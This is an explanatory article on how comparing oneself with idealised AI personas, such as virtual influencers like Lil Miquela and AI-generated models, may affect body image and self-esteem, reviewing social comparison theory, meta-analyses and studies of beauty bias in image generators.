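# Upward Social Comparison with Idealised AI Personas and Its Effects on Self-Image and Aspiration

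## What is upward social comparison, and what is an idealised AI persona?

Upward social comparison means judging oneself against someone who seems better off in looks, ability, wealth or character. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in comparisons with real people such as classmates, colleagues, celebrities and magazine models. For about ten years, companies have also shown the public artificial people, many of them given perfect skin and enviable lives. Researchers have begun to ask whether people compare themselves with these figures too, and whether doing so makes them feel worse or encourages them.

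The best-known of these figures is Lil Miquela. Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou created the character with computer graphics and published its first Instagram post on 23 April 2016, without explaining what it was. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes how, two years later, a staged "hack" storyline revealed that Miquela was the product of Brud, a Los Angeles start-up. Dapper Labs, a maker of video games and digital collectibles, bought Brud in 2021 and now runs the account.

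Miquela's followers see the photo diary of a 22-year-old Brazilian American from Downey, California, who has songs, magazine covers and campaigns for Calvin Klein and Prada. A team creates the story lines, images and captions, according to The Star's *They're famous. They're everywhere. And they're fake* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. In August 2025 the team posted a selfie of Miquela with the American politician Nancy Pelosi at a music festival. A Dapper vice president cites as a selling point that the character can open a gallery in London and a coffee shop in Los Angeles on the same day. The company deliberately makes the images less than photorealistic and does not hide that Miquela is artificial. Even so, Hughes (2026), in *Virtual Influencers and Intimacy*, suggests that users may assume, without quite thinking about it, that there is one person behind the account, because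 that is what they are used to.

According to *Cuáles son las 10 de creadoras de contenido hechas con IA* (Duran San Juan, 2026), the account had 2.2 million followers and more than 1,500 posts in October 2026. A year earlier it had nearly 2.5 million followers.

### Kinds of AI persona

Miquela is a virtual influencer, a computer-generated character with its own social media account, which people or software run. Artists built the early ones in 3D modelling software and rendered them frame by frame, which took a lot of labour. From 2023, generative AI made them much cheaper to produce. An operator now writes a character brief (a name, an age, a city, a backstory), adapts an image generator on reference pictures to keep the face consistent, and may leave the captions and replies to a language model. Some newer characters also look much more like photographs. Mia Zelu, a blonde, blue-eyed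 character whose makers posted pictures of it at Wimbledon in 2025, had 167,000 followers at the time, and many commenters seemed convinced it was a real woman.

Follower counts are a poor guide to how many people look at a persona long enough to compare themselves with it. In a May 2025 poll of 2,001 Generation Z Americans, 40% followed a virtual influencer, but the pollster was a marketing platform. Digiday's *Virtual influencers click with young audiences, yet brands’ interest wanes* (2025), which reports the poll, also puts Miquela in only the 14th percentile for engagement on Instagram. Lu do Magalu, a Brazilian retailer's character, has 9.7 million followers, but Duran San Juan found that the most popular of its recent posts had 609 likes.

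An AI-generated model is a person-like figure made with an image generator for an advertisement, shop page or post. It usually has no social media account or backstory. The clothing brand Guess used one in an advertisement in the August 2025 print edition of *Vogue* and disclosed this only in small print. Because readers see only the model's appearance, and only briefly, it is the type of AI persona most like a retouched fashion photograph. Experiments have on the whole found that such photographs do modest harm to body image.

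AI companions and assistants reply to their users. Meta launched 28 AI characters in September 2023, and in July 2024 it opened AI Studio, a tool for making such characters, to users in the United States. *Virtual Influencers versus Real Connections*, an interview study of virtual influencers' followers, distinguishes the followers' bonds, which are one-sided and grow with repeated contact, from conversations with a company's chatbot, which are two-sided, brief and practical. A companion character has features of both, since it replies and people keep coming back to it. If users compare themselves with it, they probably compare conduct, such as patience or wit, more than looks. There is little research on comparisons of conduct. McComb, Vanman and Tobin (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure*, pooled 48 articles reporting experiments, and most of the studies dealt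 with appearance.

AI is also used to improve pictures of real people. In March 2025 the clothing chain H&M announced that 30 models had agreed to have AI "digital twins" made of them, and a filter that smooths the skin in a friend's selfie does something similar on a small scale. In both cases the person exists, but the picture differs from their actual body and life.

A persona of any of these kinds is idealised when its makers present its looks, life or conduct as close to perfect. Many do so almost by default. Virtual influencers "never have an off day", according to *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* (Durante, 2026), and never say anything unscripted. But idealisation can be partial. *These 5 ‘influencers’ are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026) includes, alongside glamorous models, an AI granny who is friendly with the Biebers. Her social life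 may be idealised even though few people would see her face as an appearance ideal, meaning the body or face that a culture treats as most attractive, such as the thin ideal or the lean, muscular "fit" ideal.

### Looking up and looking down

Social comparison theory comes from the American psychologist Leon Festinger, whose 1954 paper *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* started from the hypothesis that humans have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. People prefer an objective measure when one is available, such as a stopwatch for a runner. Otherwise, they compare themselves with other people. There is no objective measure of whether someone is attractive, interesting or successful enough for their age, so people rely heavily on comparison to judge these things.

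Festinger also expected people to compare themselves with others who resemble them, because similar people are the most informative. A chess beginner, for example, learns little about their own progress from losing to a grandmaster. By that reasoning, a computer-generated character should be a poor choice for comparison, so the fact that people use one needs explaining.

People do not compare themselves only with others. Morina (2021), in *Comparisons Inform Me Who I Am*, also includes comparisons with one's past or future self, the self one might have been had life gone differently, and an ideal or norm. Adopting an appearance ideal as one's own standard is called internalisation. An idealised persona could in principle do harm in two ways. A viewer might compare herself with the picture on the screen for a few seconds, or she might internalise the look and keep comparing herself with it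 long after closing the app.

Downward comparison means comparing oneself with someone who seems worse off. According to McComb and colleagues, people usually compare upward in the hope of improving themselves and often end up envious, anxious or frustrated, while they compare downward to feel better and usually succeed. But Buunk, Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1990), in *The Affective Consequences of Social Comparison*, found that comparison in either direction can produce good or bad feelings about oneself. Seeing a sicker patient, for example, can make someone feel lucky or make them fear that they will get worse too. In their first study, cancer patients with low self-esteem and little sense of control over their illness were more likely to take a sicker patient as bad news about themselves.

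The direction of a comparison does not determine how it feels, so psychologists also name the reaction. In a contrast reaction, people's self-evaluation moves away from the comparison figure, so a superior figure makes them feel worse. In assimilation, it moves towards the figure, so a superior figure encourages them. The worry about idealised AI personas is that upward comparison with them will end in contrast.

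### The selective accessibility model

Mussweiler (2003), in *Comparison processes in social judgment*, tried to explain why the same sort of figure discourages one person and encourages another by looking at what people call to mind about themselves while they compare.

The process starts with a quick judgement of similarity. According to *Lift Me Up by Looking Down*, a study of how stories affect social comparison, people automatically form an overall impression of the other person from obvious features such as gender, age and group, which gives them a hunch that the person is like or unlike them. They then search their memory to test this hunch, and mostly retrieve facts about themselves that fit it. The process gets its name because comparing makes a selected part of one's self-knowledge accessible. People then judge themselves on whatever came to mind, and the judgement shifts towards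 the other person or away from them.

A 21-year-old student in Los Angeles who sings and puts her songs online might rate her musical prospects at 6 out of 10. She then sees a post announcing a new single by Miquela. The post could raise or lower her rating, depending on what she notices first, even though her actual record hasn't changed. If she first notices Miquela's age, home town and singing, she might feel that Miquela is like her, think of the song she finished last month and the small crowd that stayed to the end of her last show, and raise her rating to 7. If she first notices the styling and the Prada campaign, she might feel that Miquela is nothing like her, remember the show that nobody came to and the spots on her chin, and lower her rating to 5.

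The comparison is more complicated because Miquela is artificial. In the favourable case, the student's memories are true, but the similarity that prompted them is fiction written by a team at Dapper Labs. If she remembers that Miquela is computer-generated, she has found another difference, which on Mussweiler's account should push her towards contrast, unless it leads her to drop the comparison altogether. Followers' reactions do seem to vary. Those interviewed in *Virtual Influencers versus Real Connections* described jealousy and scorn, but also motivation and gratitude. Interviews of this kind cannot establish how common each reaction is.

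Experimenters can test the model by influencing people's hunch about how similar they are to someone else. *Perceived similarity determines social comparison effects* reports an experiment with 248 people, in which some were told to look for similarities and others to look for differences. They then read about someone who was more or less physically active than average, and rated their own activity, their confidence in keeping it up and their intention to exercise. The conclusion was that the effects of the comparison depended on how similar participants felt to that person.

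### How researchers measure the effect

Much of the research on idealised images measures body dissatisfaction, meaning negative feelings about one's own body. A state measure records these feelings at the moment, typically on a short scale right after participants look at pictures, while a trait measure records the lasting tendency. Ten minutes of images can shift a state score, but showing that images have changed a trait takes a much longer study, so most experiments provide evidence about passing feelings.

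McComb and colleagues describe two studies by Vogel and colleagues that measured trait and state self-esteem. In a survey, people who used Facebook more often had lower trait self-esteem. In a follow-up experiment, participants looked briefly at a made-up profile. Those who saw an attractive, fit and healthy person reported lower state self-esteem than those who saw someone unimpressive.

The experiment doesn't show whether the impressive profile lowered self-esteem or the unimpressive one raised it. A neutral control group helps to separate these possibilities. Its members see images without people, such as landscapes, so that researchers can rule out other causes of change. One Facebook experiment used a page without any social content for the same purpose. Researchers can also use a pre-post design, which measures the same people before and after they see something. Morina's example is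 a 1970 study in which job applicants filled in a form at a table shared with either a well-dressed, organised young man ("Mr. Clean") or a dishevelled one ("Mr. Dirty"), and the researchers recorded how each applicant's self-esteem changed. Without a control group, however, changes in a pre-post design may occur because people get bored between the two measurements or guess what the researcher is looking for.

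Researchers often use Hedges' g to compare results from different scales. It is the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. McComb and colleagues found an overall g of −0.24 for upward comparison on social media, relative to downward comparison and control conditions. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, that would be a drop of about 5 points. If scores follow a bell curve, about 59 in 100 people in the downward comparison and control conditions would score above the average person in the upward comparison group, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

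### What sixty years of experiments found

Gerber, Wheeler and Suls (2018), in *A social comparison theory meta-analysis 60+ years on*, combined the results of more than 60 years of research, covering 145 publications by Morina's count. They examined whom people choose to compare themselves with and how those comparisons affect them.

In one classic set-up for studying which comparisons people choose, the experimenter tells participants that they came fourth out of seven on a test and lets them see one other person's score. When participants could choose only between a higher and a lower scorer, and their self-image was not threatened, they strongly preferred the higher scorer. Threat did not make downward comparison the dominant choice. The preference for looking up was less clear when participants could also choose someone at about their own level. Gerber and colleagues suspect that people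 look up because they think well of themselves and hope to confirm that they are close to the best, but then find that they are not.

On a social media feed, unlike in this set-up, the user does only part of the choosing. Comparisons are also more frequent. McComb and colleagues cite a finding of about three in 20 minutes on Facebook, compared with roughly one a day offline.

Contrast was by far the most common reaction, and it was strongest for people's estimates of their own ability. The results give Mussweiler's model uneven support. Priming people to think about differences produced contrast, with effect estimates between −0.44 and −0.27, but priming for similarity produced only very weak assimilation. Kamarova, Papaioannou and Chatzisarantis (2021), in *Current Perspectives on Social Comparisons and Their Effects*, consider this only partial confirmation because they read the model as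 making assimilation the default. In practice, assimilation seems to require something further, such as priming, identification with the figure or an uncertain situation. Contrast should therefore be the default expectation for a flawless AI persona. Its likely strength is less clear, because Gerber and colleagues also found that comparisons had stronger effects when the other person was close to the participant, and Miquela is not close to anyone.

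According to McComb and colleagues, Gerber and colleagues found no significant effects of comparison on mood, self-esteem or behaviour, although people rated their abilities lower and were less satisfied with their performance after comparing themselves upward. These findings combine many designs, and mood did worsen in some of them. In experiments that varied participants' own standing, the estimated effects on mood were large, from −0.83 to −0.65.

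Researchers have often inferred contrast or assimilation from measures of mood or self-esteem, but Morina argues that a comparison can affect each of these differently. Someone whose friend wins a prize may think less of her own talent and still be in a good mood because she enjoys the reflected glory. A study of AI personas that measures only mood could therefore miss a change in how viewers rate their looks. Similarly, a fall in body satisfaction does not by itself show that self-esteem has fallen.

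On social media, however, McComb and colleagues found that upward comparison had a small negative effect on self-esteem (g = −0.21). *“Looking up” linked to feeling down*, a 2026 meta-analysis of correlational studies, found that people who compare upwards more online tend to have lower self-esteem, with a correlation of −0.25. This correlation doesn't show which comes first, since people who already have low self-esteem may compare upwards more.

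## How much have idealised and retouched images harmed self-image?

People usually feel somewhat worse about their own bodies straight after looking at idealised pictures of other people. Researchers disagree about how much worse, and the evidence that the feeling lasts is much weaker. If viewers react to an AI-generated model as they do to a retouched photograph, on average they should feel slightly worse for a while, and some should feel much worse.

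### How big is the drop?

McComb and colleagues found an overall g of −0.24, based on 118 effects in 7,679 people. (A study that measures both mood and body satisfaction supplies two effects.) The effect was largest on body image, with a g of −0.31 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to −0.22. The effects on self-esteem and mental health (which they defined as depression and anxiety at the moment) were both −0.21, and the effect on well-being was −0.19.

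If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.31 means that the average young woman who has seen the idealised pictures would rank about 38th from the bottom in body satisfaction among 100 young women who have not, instead of in the middle. The two groups' scores would still overlap by almost 90%.

Many of the women in the comparison groups had also seen pictures of people. Of the 118 effects, 82 compared idealised content with neutral content, and 36 compared it with content about people who seemed worse off than the viewer. People tend to feel better after comparing themselves with someone worse off, so one would expect a bigger gap in those 36 effects. It was smaller (−0.16, against −0.27 for neutral content), which McComb and colleagues found surprising. Perhaps any picture of a person, unlike a landscape, makes viewers think about their own looks. If so, some of the harm in these experiments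 comes from being reminded of one's own body, and even a plain-looking AI character might do a little of it.

*Social media, body image, and the question of causation* (de Valle, Gallego-García and colleagues, 2021) combined 24 experimental samples, with 3,816 people in total, that compared appearance-ideal images from social media with content unrelated to appearance. The effect on body image was −0.61, about twice the previous estimate, which would put the average viewer at 27th place in the line-up.

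A few extreme results explain part of the difference. When de Valle and colleagues removed the outliers, the effect shrank but remained significant. They also used only control groups that saw nothing related to appearance, and McComb's team also found larger effects with neutral controls. The smaller estimate of −0.31 therefore looks like the safer baseline for AI personas, though an experiment that compares AI-generated models with landscapes could find a larger effect.

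Fioravanti, Bocci Benucci and colleagues (2022), in *How the Exposure to Beauty Ideals on Social Networking Sites Influences Body*, reviewed 43 experiments with a total of 8,637 participants. They thought the experiments differed too much to average, so they described the results in words. The typical experiment measured participants before and after they saw the pictures, and had a neutral control group that saw travel pictures. The reviewers concluded that idealised pictures increase body dissatisfaction in young women and young men.

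It also found some evidence that comparison is the reason. In several of the experiments, the amount of comparing participants did while looking at the pictures accounted statistically for the effect on their body image. In many other experiments, researchers only assumed this link. McComb and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how often people in the studies compared themselves with anyone, or in which direction.

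McComb and colleagues found about the same effect whether studies showed people pictures chosen by researchers or asked them to use their own accounts as usual. Ordinary feeds apparently contain plenty of people who seem better off, so the effect doesn't seem to be exaggerated by researchers choosing unusually perfect pictures.

### Does the retouching itself do harm?

An experiment that compares photos of a beautiful woman with photos of a beach can't separate the effect of retouching from the effects of her face, clothes or weight. The older research on magazine models has the same problem. Bould, Carnegie and colleagues went through the 80 studies in an earlier meta-analysis of thin models for *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception* (2018), and found that 75 either had no control group or compared the models with neutral images. To isolate the effect of retouching,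 researchers have to show the same person with and without it.

In *Picture Perfect*, Kleemans, Daalmans and colleagues (2018) tested how edited Instagram photos affect body image in 144 girls. According to a student's review on a Université de Nantes blog, the girls were 14 to 18 years old, and each saw ten photos of a teenage girl, either in the original or in an edited version. They then rated how they felt about their looks and answered 11 questions about how much they tend to compare themselves with other people. The girls who saw the edited photos had a poorer body image, and the harm was greater for those who compare themselves more. The review reports no significant effect for girls with a low tendency to compare. But all the girls answered the comparison questions after seeing the photos, which may have influenced their answers.

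The girls rated the edited photos more positively than the originals, although the edited photos did more harm. They noticed the filters and effects but mostly missed the reshaping of the bodies, and they considered both sets of photos realistic.

Bould and colleagues took photographs of ten women of healthy weight, blurred the faces, and digitally narrowed or widened the bodies to make underweight and overweight versions, so that the three sets differed only in the women's apparent weight. Ninety women aged 18 to 25 then spent about 15 minutes on a memory task that kept them looking at the bodies in one of the sets. Afterwards they looked in a full-length mirror and rated their own size and how satisfied they were with it. A second study repeated this with 96 women who were already unhappy with their bodies. In both studies, women who had seen healthy-weight or overweight bodies were more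 satisfied with their own size than women who had seen underweight ones.

However, the thin pictures did not obviously make women feel worse. In the second study, average satisfaction rose from 3.72 to 3.81 out of 10 among women who saw underweight bodies, from 3.85 to 4.32 among those who saw healthy-weight bodies, and from 4.20 to 5.25 among those who saw overweight bodies. The larger bodies may have reassured women while the thin ones had no effect. But average satisfaction rose in every group in both studies, perhaps because of the mirror or because the women were rating themselves for a second time, so the thin pictures may instead have held back a rise that would have happened anyway. The design had no neutral control group, which could have shown which explanation was right.

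Other tests of retouching are less informative. Nerini (2022) showed 105 women either an enhanced Instagram picture of a woman, the same picture beside its original with a disclaimer, or a neutral image, and body dissatisfaction did not differ between the groups. With one post and about 35 women per group, the study was likely to detect only a large effect. Convertino and Rodgers (2016) tested advertisements from Aerie, a clothing brand that had stopped retouching its pictures, and found preliminary support for these advertisements doing less harm to body image.

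Retouching therefore probably adds some harm of its own, at least for girls who often compare themselves with others, but this conclusion depends heavily on one modest experiment. Researchers can't replicate that experiment exactly with AI-generated models, which have no unedited original. The closest substitute for one is a photograph of a real person in similar clothes and a similar pose.

### Influencers, fame and video

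Virtual influencers have followers and profile pages, so experiments with human influencers are a closer match than those with magazine models. In *Does Influencers Popularity Actually Matter*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied 420 women aged 18 to 35 who used RED (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese app for sharing photos, short videos and text. Two groups saw the profile pages of three real but little-known influencers and 24 photos of them, each for at least 15 seconds. The researchers edited the pages to show one group more than a million followers and the other fewer than a thousand. A control group saw accounts with nature photos.

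Both groups that saw influencers ended up less satisfied with their bodies, and in a worse mood, than the control group. Among women whose distance from their own ideal body was average, the gap in body satisfaction on a 100-point scale was about 6 points for the popular influencers and 7.5 for the obscure ones. These gaps are between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, somewhat larger than McComb's average for body image. The difference between popular and obscure influencers was not significant.

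How far a woman felt from her ideal mattered much more. After seeing the influencers, women who felt close to their ideal were 3 to 7 points more satisfied than the control group, which looks like assimilation, while women who felt far from it were almost 19 points less satisfied. That difference is more than a standard deviation, far larger than pooled experiments find, and a replication would probably find a smaller one. But the pattern fits Mussweiler's model, because a woman near her ideal can easily find ways in which she resembles the influencer.

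Other experiments also suggest that fame adds little. Fioravanti and colleagues describe one in which 138 female students in Australia looked at 15 pictures of attractive celebrities, attractive strangers their own age, or travel scenes. The pictures of celebrities and strangers increased body dissatisfaction by about the same amount. *The effect of Instagram “likes” on women’s social comparison* (2018) reports that thin-ideal images left women more dissatisfied with their bodies and faces than images of average-looking women did. The number of likes did not affect how they felt about their bodies, but more likes made them less happy with their faces.

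For AI personas, this suggests that follower counts matter mainly because they determine how many people see a picture. An unnamed AI-generated model that someone scrolls past could do about as much harm per view as a character with two million followers.

Idealised videos can also harm self-image. Gurtala and Fardouly (2023) showed young women, aged 19 on average, idealised content as either images or short TikTok-style videos, while a comparison group saw content without people. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the women watched for only about a minute and a half. Both idealised formats made women less satisfied with their appearance and worsened their mood, and women compared themselves upward equally often with either. This matters because AI tools can now produce video personas as well as still ones.

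### Which comes first, the comparison or the dissatisfaction?

Outside the laboratory, the link between comparison and body concerns looks much stronger. *The association between social comparison in social media, body image concerns* (Bonfanti, Melchiori and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies with 55,440 participants. The average correlation between online social comparison and body image concerns was .454, so the two share about a fifth of their variation. People who compared themselves more also tended to have more symptoms of eating disorders (.36) and a less positive body image (−.242).

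As with self-esteem, the dissatisfaction may come first and lead people to compare themselves more. Something else, such as teasing at school or perfectionism, may also cause both. Answers to the two sets of questions may also overlap simply because someone who agrees that she often compares her body with other people's is in effect saying that her body is on her mind.

Correlations with social media use are lower than the figure of about .45 for comparison itself. Fioravanti and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 63 studies in which body image disturbance had a correlation of .114 with general social media use and .305 with use focused on appearance. The correlation rises as the measure gets closer to comparison, which would be expected if comparison harmed body image, but also if people worried about their bodies sought out pictures of bodies. Only experiments, in which researchers decide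 who sees what, can rule out the second explanation, and they find more modest effects.

### Why the long-term effect looks so small

Most of the experiments measure people's feelings within minutes. Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over months or years, find a much weaker link. De Valle and colleagues combined ten longitudinal samples with 5,177 people and found a correlation of −0.08 between social media use and body image, which means social media use accounts for less than 1% of the variation in body image.

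A clear short-term effect and a very small long-term one can both be real, and the simplest explanation is that people recover. Suppose a student normally rates her body satisfaction at 60 out of 100. She scrolls through fitness influencers over breakfast, drops to 54, and is back at 60 by lunch. An experimenter who tests her at breakfast will find a 6-point drop, but a researcher who surveys her one afternoon each year will find no change.

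There is a little direct evidence of recovery. In the second study with resized photographs, Bould and colleagues questioned 84 of the 96 women again the next day. Right after the task, satisfaction had risen by 0.38 points more among women who saw healthy-weight bodies than among those who saw underweight ones. By the next day, that difference had fallen to 0.06. The difference between women who saw overweight bodies and those who saw underweight ones shrank less, from 0.96 to 0.61. These are raw averages from about 30 women per group, so they are only rough.

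Another reason is that the two kinds of study compare different things. In an experiment, one group sees idealised pictures and the other sees none. In a longitudinal study, nearly everyone sees them, and researchers compare people who use social media a lot with people who use it less. Much of that use, such as messaging friends or watching football clips, has nothing to do with looks.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The longitudinal associations between appearance-focused social network site use and body dissatisfaction*, followed 1,999 Chinese college students for a year and asked how often they browsed content about good looks, slim or muscular bodies and nice clothes. Students who browsed it more at the start were slightly more dissatisfied with their bodies a year later (standardised coefficient 0.10). Comparison and internalisation, measured halfway through, each accounted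 for part of the link. The long-term association was small even though the study asked specifically about appearance content. It may also be an overestimate, because the analysis adjusted for gender, body mass index and general social media use, but not for how dissatisfied the students were at the start.

Small drops may also build up. McComb and colleagues describe a study by Midgley and colleagues in which people scrolled through their own feeds and rated themselves after each post. The small drops accumulated, and by the end of the session their self-esteem, mood and life satisfaction had all fallen. If much of each session's drop lasted, years of scrolling would leave heavy users far less happy with their bodies than light users, and the longitudinal studies find no gap that large. But they could miss a change that affected everyone. If a whole generation came to see a thinner body as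 normal, heavy and light users would shift together, and the correlation between use and body satisfaction would stay near zero.

In *Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception of and satisfaction* (Bould, Noonan and colleagues, 2020), 93 women aged 18 to 30 did a five-minute memory task twice a day for a week, using photographs of the same eight women altered to look underweight, overweight or neither. Each participant saw more than 1,900 images on average. Afterwards, the women who had seen underweight bodies judged about six fewer of 90 test images of other women to be underweight, and about six more to be overweight, than the women who had seen bodies of neither kind.

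The women's satisfaction with their own size did not differ between the groups, but their ideal did seem to change. When asked to adjust a computer avatar to the size and shape they would most like to have, those who had seen thinner bodies built thinner avatars. That would be worrying for AI personas, since an ideal that shifts gradually could do harm without any noticeable drop in mood. But the evidence weakened after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how much the women used media (p = 0.10). Another, less worrying possibility is that after a week of seeing thin bodies, the women thought an ordinary avatar looked large on the screen and slimmed it down to correct for that.

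The lack of change in satisfaction isn't conclusive either. Compared with the group shown bodies of neither kind, the group shown underweight bodies had a confidence interval running from 0.56 points lower to 0.88 points higher on a 10-point scale. The standard deviation was about 2 points, so an effect of −0.18 standard deviations would be a drop of only about 0.36 points, well inside that range. Bould told Dolan (2020), in *Repeatedly viewing underweight women doesn’t alter women’s body satisfaction*, that the team had used altered pictures of real women instead of airbrushed magazine images, and that questions remain about idealised photos on Instagram.

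### How far to trust the experiments

Most participants can probably guess why a psychologist would show them photos of women in bikinis and then ask how they feel about their own bodies. Some will give the answer they think the researcher wants, which would make the effect look bigger than it is. Researchers usually hide the purpose of the study to prevent this, as Kleemans's team did, but according to the Université de Nantes review, some of the girls in that study may have guessed it anyway.

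Studies with a single session and no control group are especially vulnerable to participants answering as they think the researchers expect. In *Does Exposure to Thin Ideal Bodies Increase Self-Disgust*, Rabarbari, Ascione and colleagues (2026) showed 59 healthy young women 15 photos of thin women for ten seconds each. They told participants the study's objectives beforehand and asked, for each photo, whether they would like their body to look like the woman's and whether she was thinner than them. Body satisfaction fell from 5.82 to 5.47 on a 9-point scale, and disgust at their own stomach and hips rose.

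Rabarbari and colleagues call their results "upper-bound estimates", partly because they had no control group. They also tested 13 outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and one of the significant results came from only four women whose ratings had changed. Even with these weaknesses, body satisfaction fell by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The design practically told women to compare themselves with thin models, so a passing glance at an AI-generated model on a shop page probably does not usually have a larger effect.

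Researchers can get around participants guessing a study's aim by measuring something they don't realise is part of it. In the 2018 experiments, Bould and colleagues left the women alone with a bowl of Maltesers and weighed what was left. The women who felt better about their size ate no more or less than the others. The 2020 study did the same with oat biscuits and also asked how comfortable the women would feel in 60 different outfits. It found no differences on either measure. How people say they feel about their bodies may rarely affect what they do. But the amount of chocolate someone eats in three minutes is a crude measure, because it depends on many things besides body image.

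Publication bias is another likely source of exaggeration, since journals prefer studies that find an effect. McComb and colleagues searched for unpublished studies and still found signs of it. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, which happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Only one of their two statistical tests for bias was significant. A method that estimates missing studies and adds them back in suggested that nine were missing, and reduced the overall effect from −0.24 to −0.18. That would move the average viewer from about 41st place in the line-up to about 43rd, so the correction doesn't remove the effect.

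They also scored each study's quality, which averaged about 15 out of 20. The studies scored lowest on statistical power and on keeping participants unaware of which condition they were in. Better studies did not find smaller effects, which is some reassurance that poor methods didn't create the result. It is less reassuring about participants guessing a study's purpose, since they can do that in a careful study too.

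### Age and gender

Most of the experiments involve female university students, although public worry about idealised images centres on teenage girls. Of the 43 experiments that Fioravanti and colleagues reviewed, only two were on adolescents. In the meta-analysis by McComb and colleagues, the average participant was 22 years old, and the mean ages of the samples ranged from 15 to 34. McComb and colleagues expected younger people to react more strongly and found no evidence that they did, but with so few adolescents and older adults, they could easily have missed a difference.

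Other research on age is mixed. McComb and colleagues cite an older study in which adolescents suffered more from comparison than young adults did, and another in which comparing abilities on Instagram made adolescents think about who they were and might become but made young adults doubt themselves. In a survey, 1,000 Dutch 14- and 15-year-olds reported more positive than negative emotions from comparing themselves with others on social media. The experiment by Kleemans's team is still the best evidence that retouched pictures harm teenage girls in particular, but it had no adult comparison group.

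There is even less evidence on men. About 10% of the participants in Fioravanti's review were male, roughly 900 people, compared with a quarter in McComb's meta-analysis. McComb and colleagues found that the proportion of women in a study made no difference to the effect, whereas Bonfanti and colleagues found that it did affect how strongly comparison correlated with body concerns. Both findings could be true, because men might react about as strongly as women when a researcher shows them an idealised picture, but differ in how often they compare themselves in daily life, or in how closely that habit is linked to worries about their bodies.

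Body dissatisfaction also affects men. Fioravanti and colleagues cite US estimates of 8% to 61% for men and 11% to 72% for women. In the Chinese study of college students, 44% of whom were men, Zhang and colleagues found that gender did not predict body dissatisfaction a year later once they had adjusted for the other factors.

Researchers also need different pictures and questions for men. The male ideal is usually lean and muscular, so a questionnaire about hips and thighs may miss what bothers them. In one Australian experiment in Fioravanti's review, women saw three thin bodies and men saw three muscular ones. For men and women combined, body satisfaction was 0.37 standard deviations lower than among students who saw a travel picture, but men made up only a quarter of the 189 participants.

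A more balanced experiment by Rodgers and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Fitspiration images harm body image*, included 489 men and 509 women aged 18 to 25. Some saw "fitspiration", posts of toned people meant to motivate viewers to exercise, and others saw body-positive posts. The fitspiration images harmed body image. This is a useful precedent for AI personas with muscular male bodies, which their makers can also present as motivation.

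## How idealised are AI personas, and can viewers tell they are artificial?

Image generators usually depict people as young, lean and good-looking, even when users request none of these traits. In tests of single portraits, adults' average accuracy at telling artificial people from real ones has ranged from below 50% to about 85%, depending on the pictures, and older people do much worse than younger ones.

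### What the generators draw

Delaney Thibodeau and four colleagues made 300 pictures of people with the image generators Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. According to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*, 120 of them came from neutral prompts such as "a full-body portrait photo image of a female". Other prompts asked for athletes. The researchers coded each picture for demographics, body fat, muscularity, how tight and revealing the clothes were, and visible signs of disability such as a mobility device. They judged facial attractiveness by features such as neat, shiny hair, clear skin and symmetry.

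*How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia* (Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish, 2026) reports that, in 300 AI-generated pictures, all the female figures looked young, 87.5% were thin and 87.5% wore revealing clothes. Of the male figures, 93.3% looked young, 68.4% were lean and 54.2% were muscular. Of the athletes, 98.4% were lean and 93.4% were muscular. When the prompt asked only for "an athlete", 90% of the pictures showed a man. None of the 300 pictures showed a visible disability, and the University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025) adds that most of the bodies were white.

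Real athletes are often lean too, so the pictures from neutral prompts are better evidence of idealisation. None of those 120 pictures showed a woman over 40 or a bald man, and more than 90% had the tidy hair, clear skin and symmetrical features on the researchers' list. The team compared men with women and athletes with non-athletes but didn't compare AI pictures with photographs, so the results can't show whether the generators idealise people more than Instagram users or magazine editors do.

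In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) compared AI pictures with photographs, but only of faces. They gave 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026 the same simple prompts, which specified details such as sex, ethnicity and occupation but never looks. Then 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of 1,374 AI-generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. For all 23 generators with enough rated faces, the average was higher, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points.

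The researchers also scored the faces with software trained on human ratings and compared them with profile photographs of professional fashion models. The fashion models scored higher on average, but 23% of the generated faces scored higher than the median model, as did 37% of those from prompts for women. An AI-generated face need not be more beautiful than every human face, but it is now easier for anyone to get a face that would stand out at a modelling agency.

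Newer generators have not clearly become less flattering. When measured by software, the gap between Midjourney's faces and photographs fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, but in human ratings it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points. Alvero and colleagues trust the human ratings more because the software's ratings agreed with them only moderately.

Image generators idealise some groups more than others. The software gave the highest scores to faces from prompts for white people and the lowest to faces from prompts for Nigerians. Bias in the software could explain some of this difference, but the gap between white and Black faces was much larger in generated pictures than in photographs. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, which asked women and non-binary social media users to judge 1,200 pictures from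 two generators. In 86.5% of the pictures the people had lighter skin, and in 74% they looked young.

### Why the pictures converge on one ideal

AI personas look idealised partly because of the pictures used to train image generators. Generators learn from huge collections of internet images, where young and attractive people are already over-represented, and developers then filter those collections. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a widely used filter that scores how appealing each picture is. Developers used it to select about 1.2 billion images for training models such as Stable Diffusion. The audit found that the filter disproportionately kept pictures whose captions mention women and dropped those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

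Users' prompts also matter, but they can't be the main cause, since the Toronto team and Alvero's team both got idealised people without asking for them. Prompting for less idealised people can backfire. When Dinkar and colleagues prompted for traits that people often consider unattractive, such as a wide nose, raters found the results more sexually explicit.

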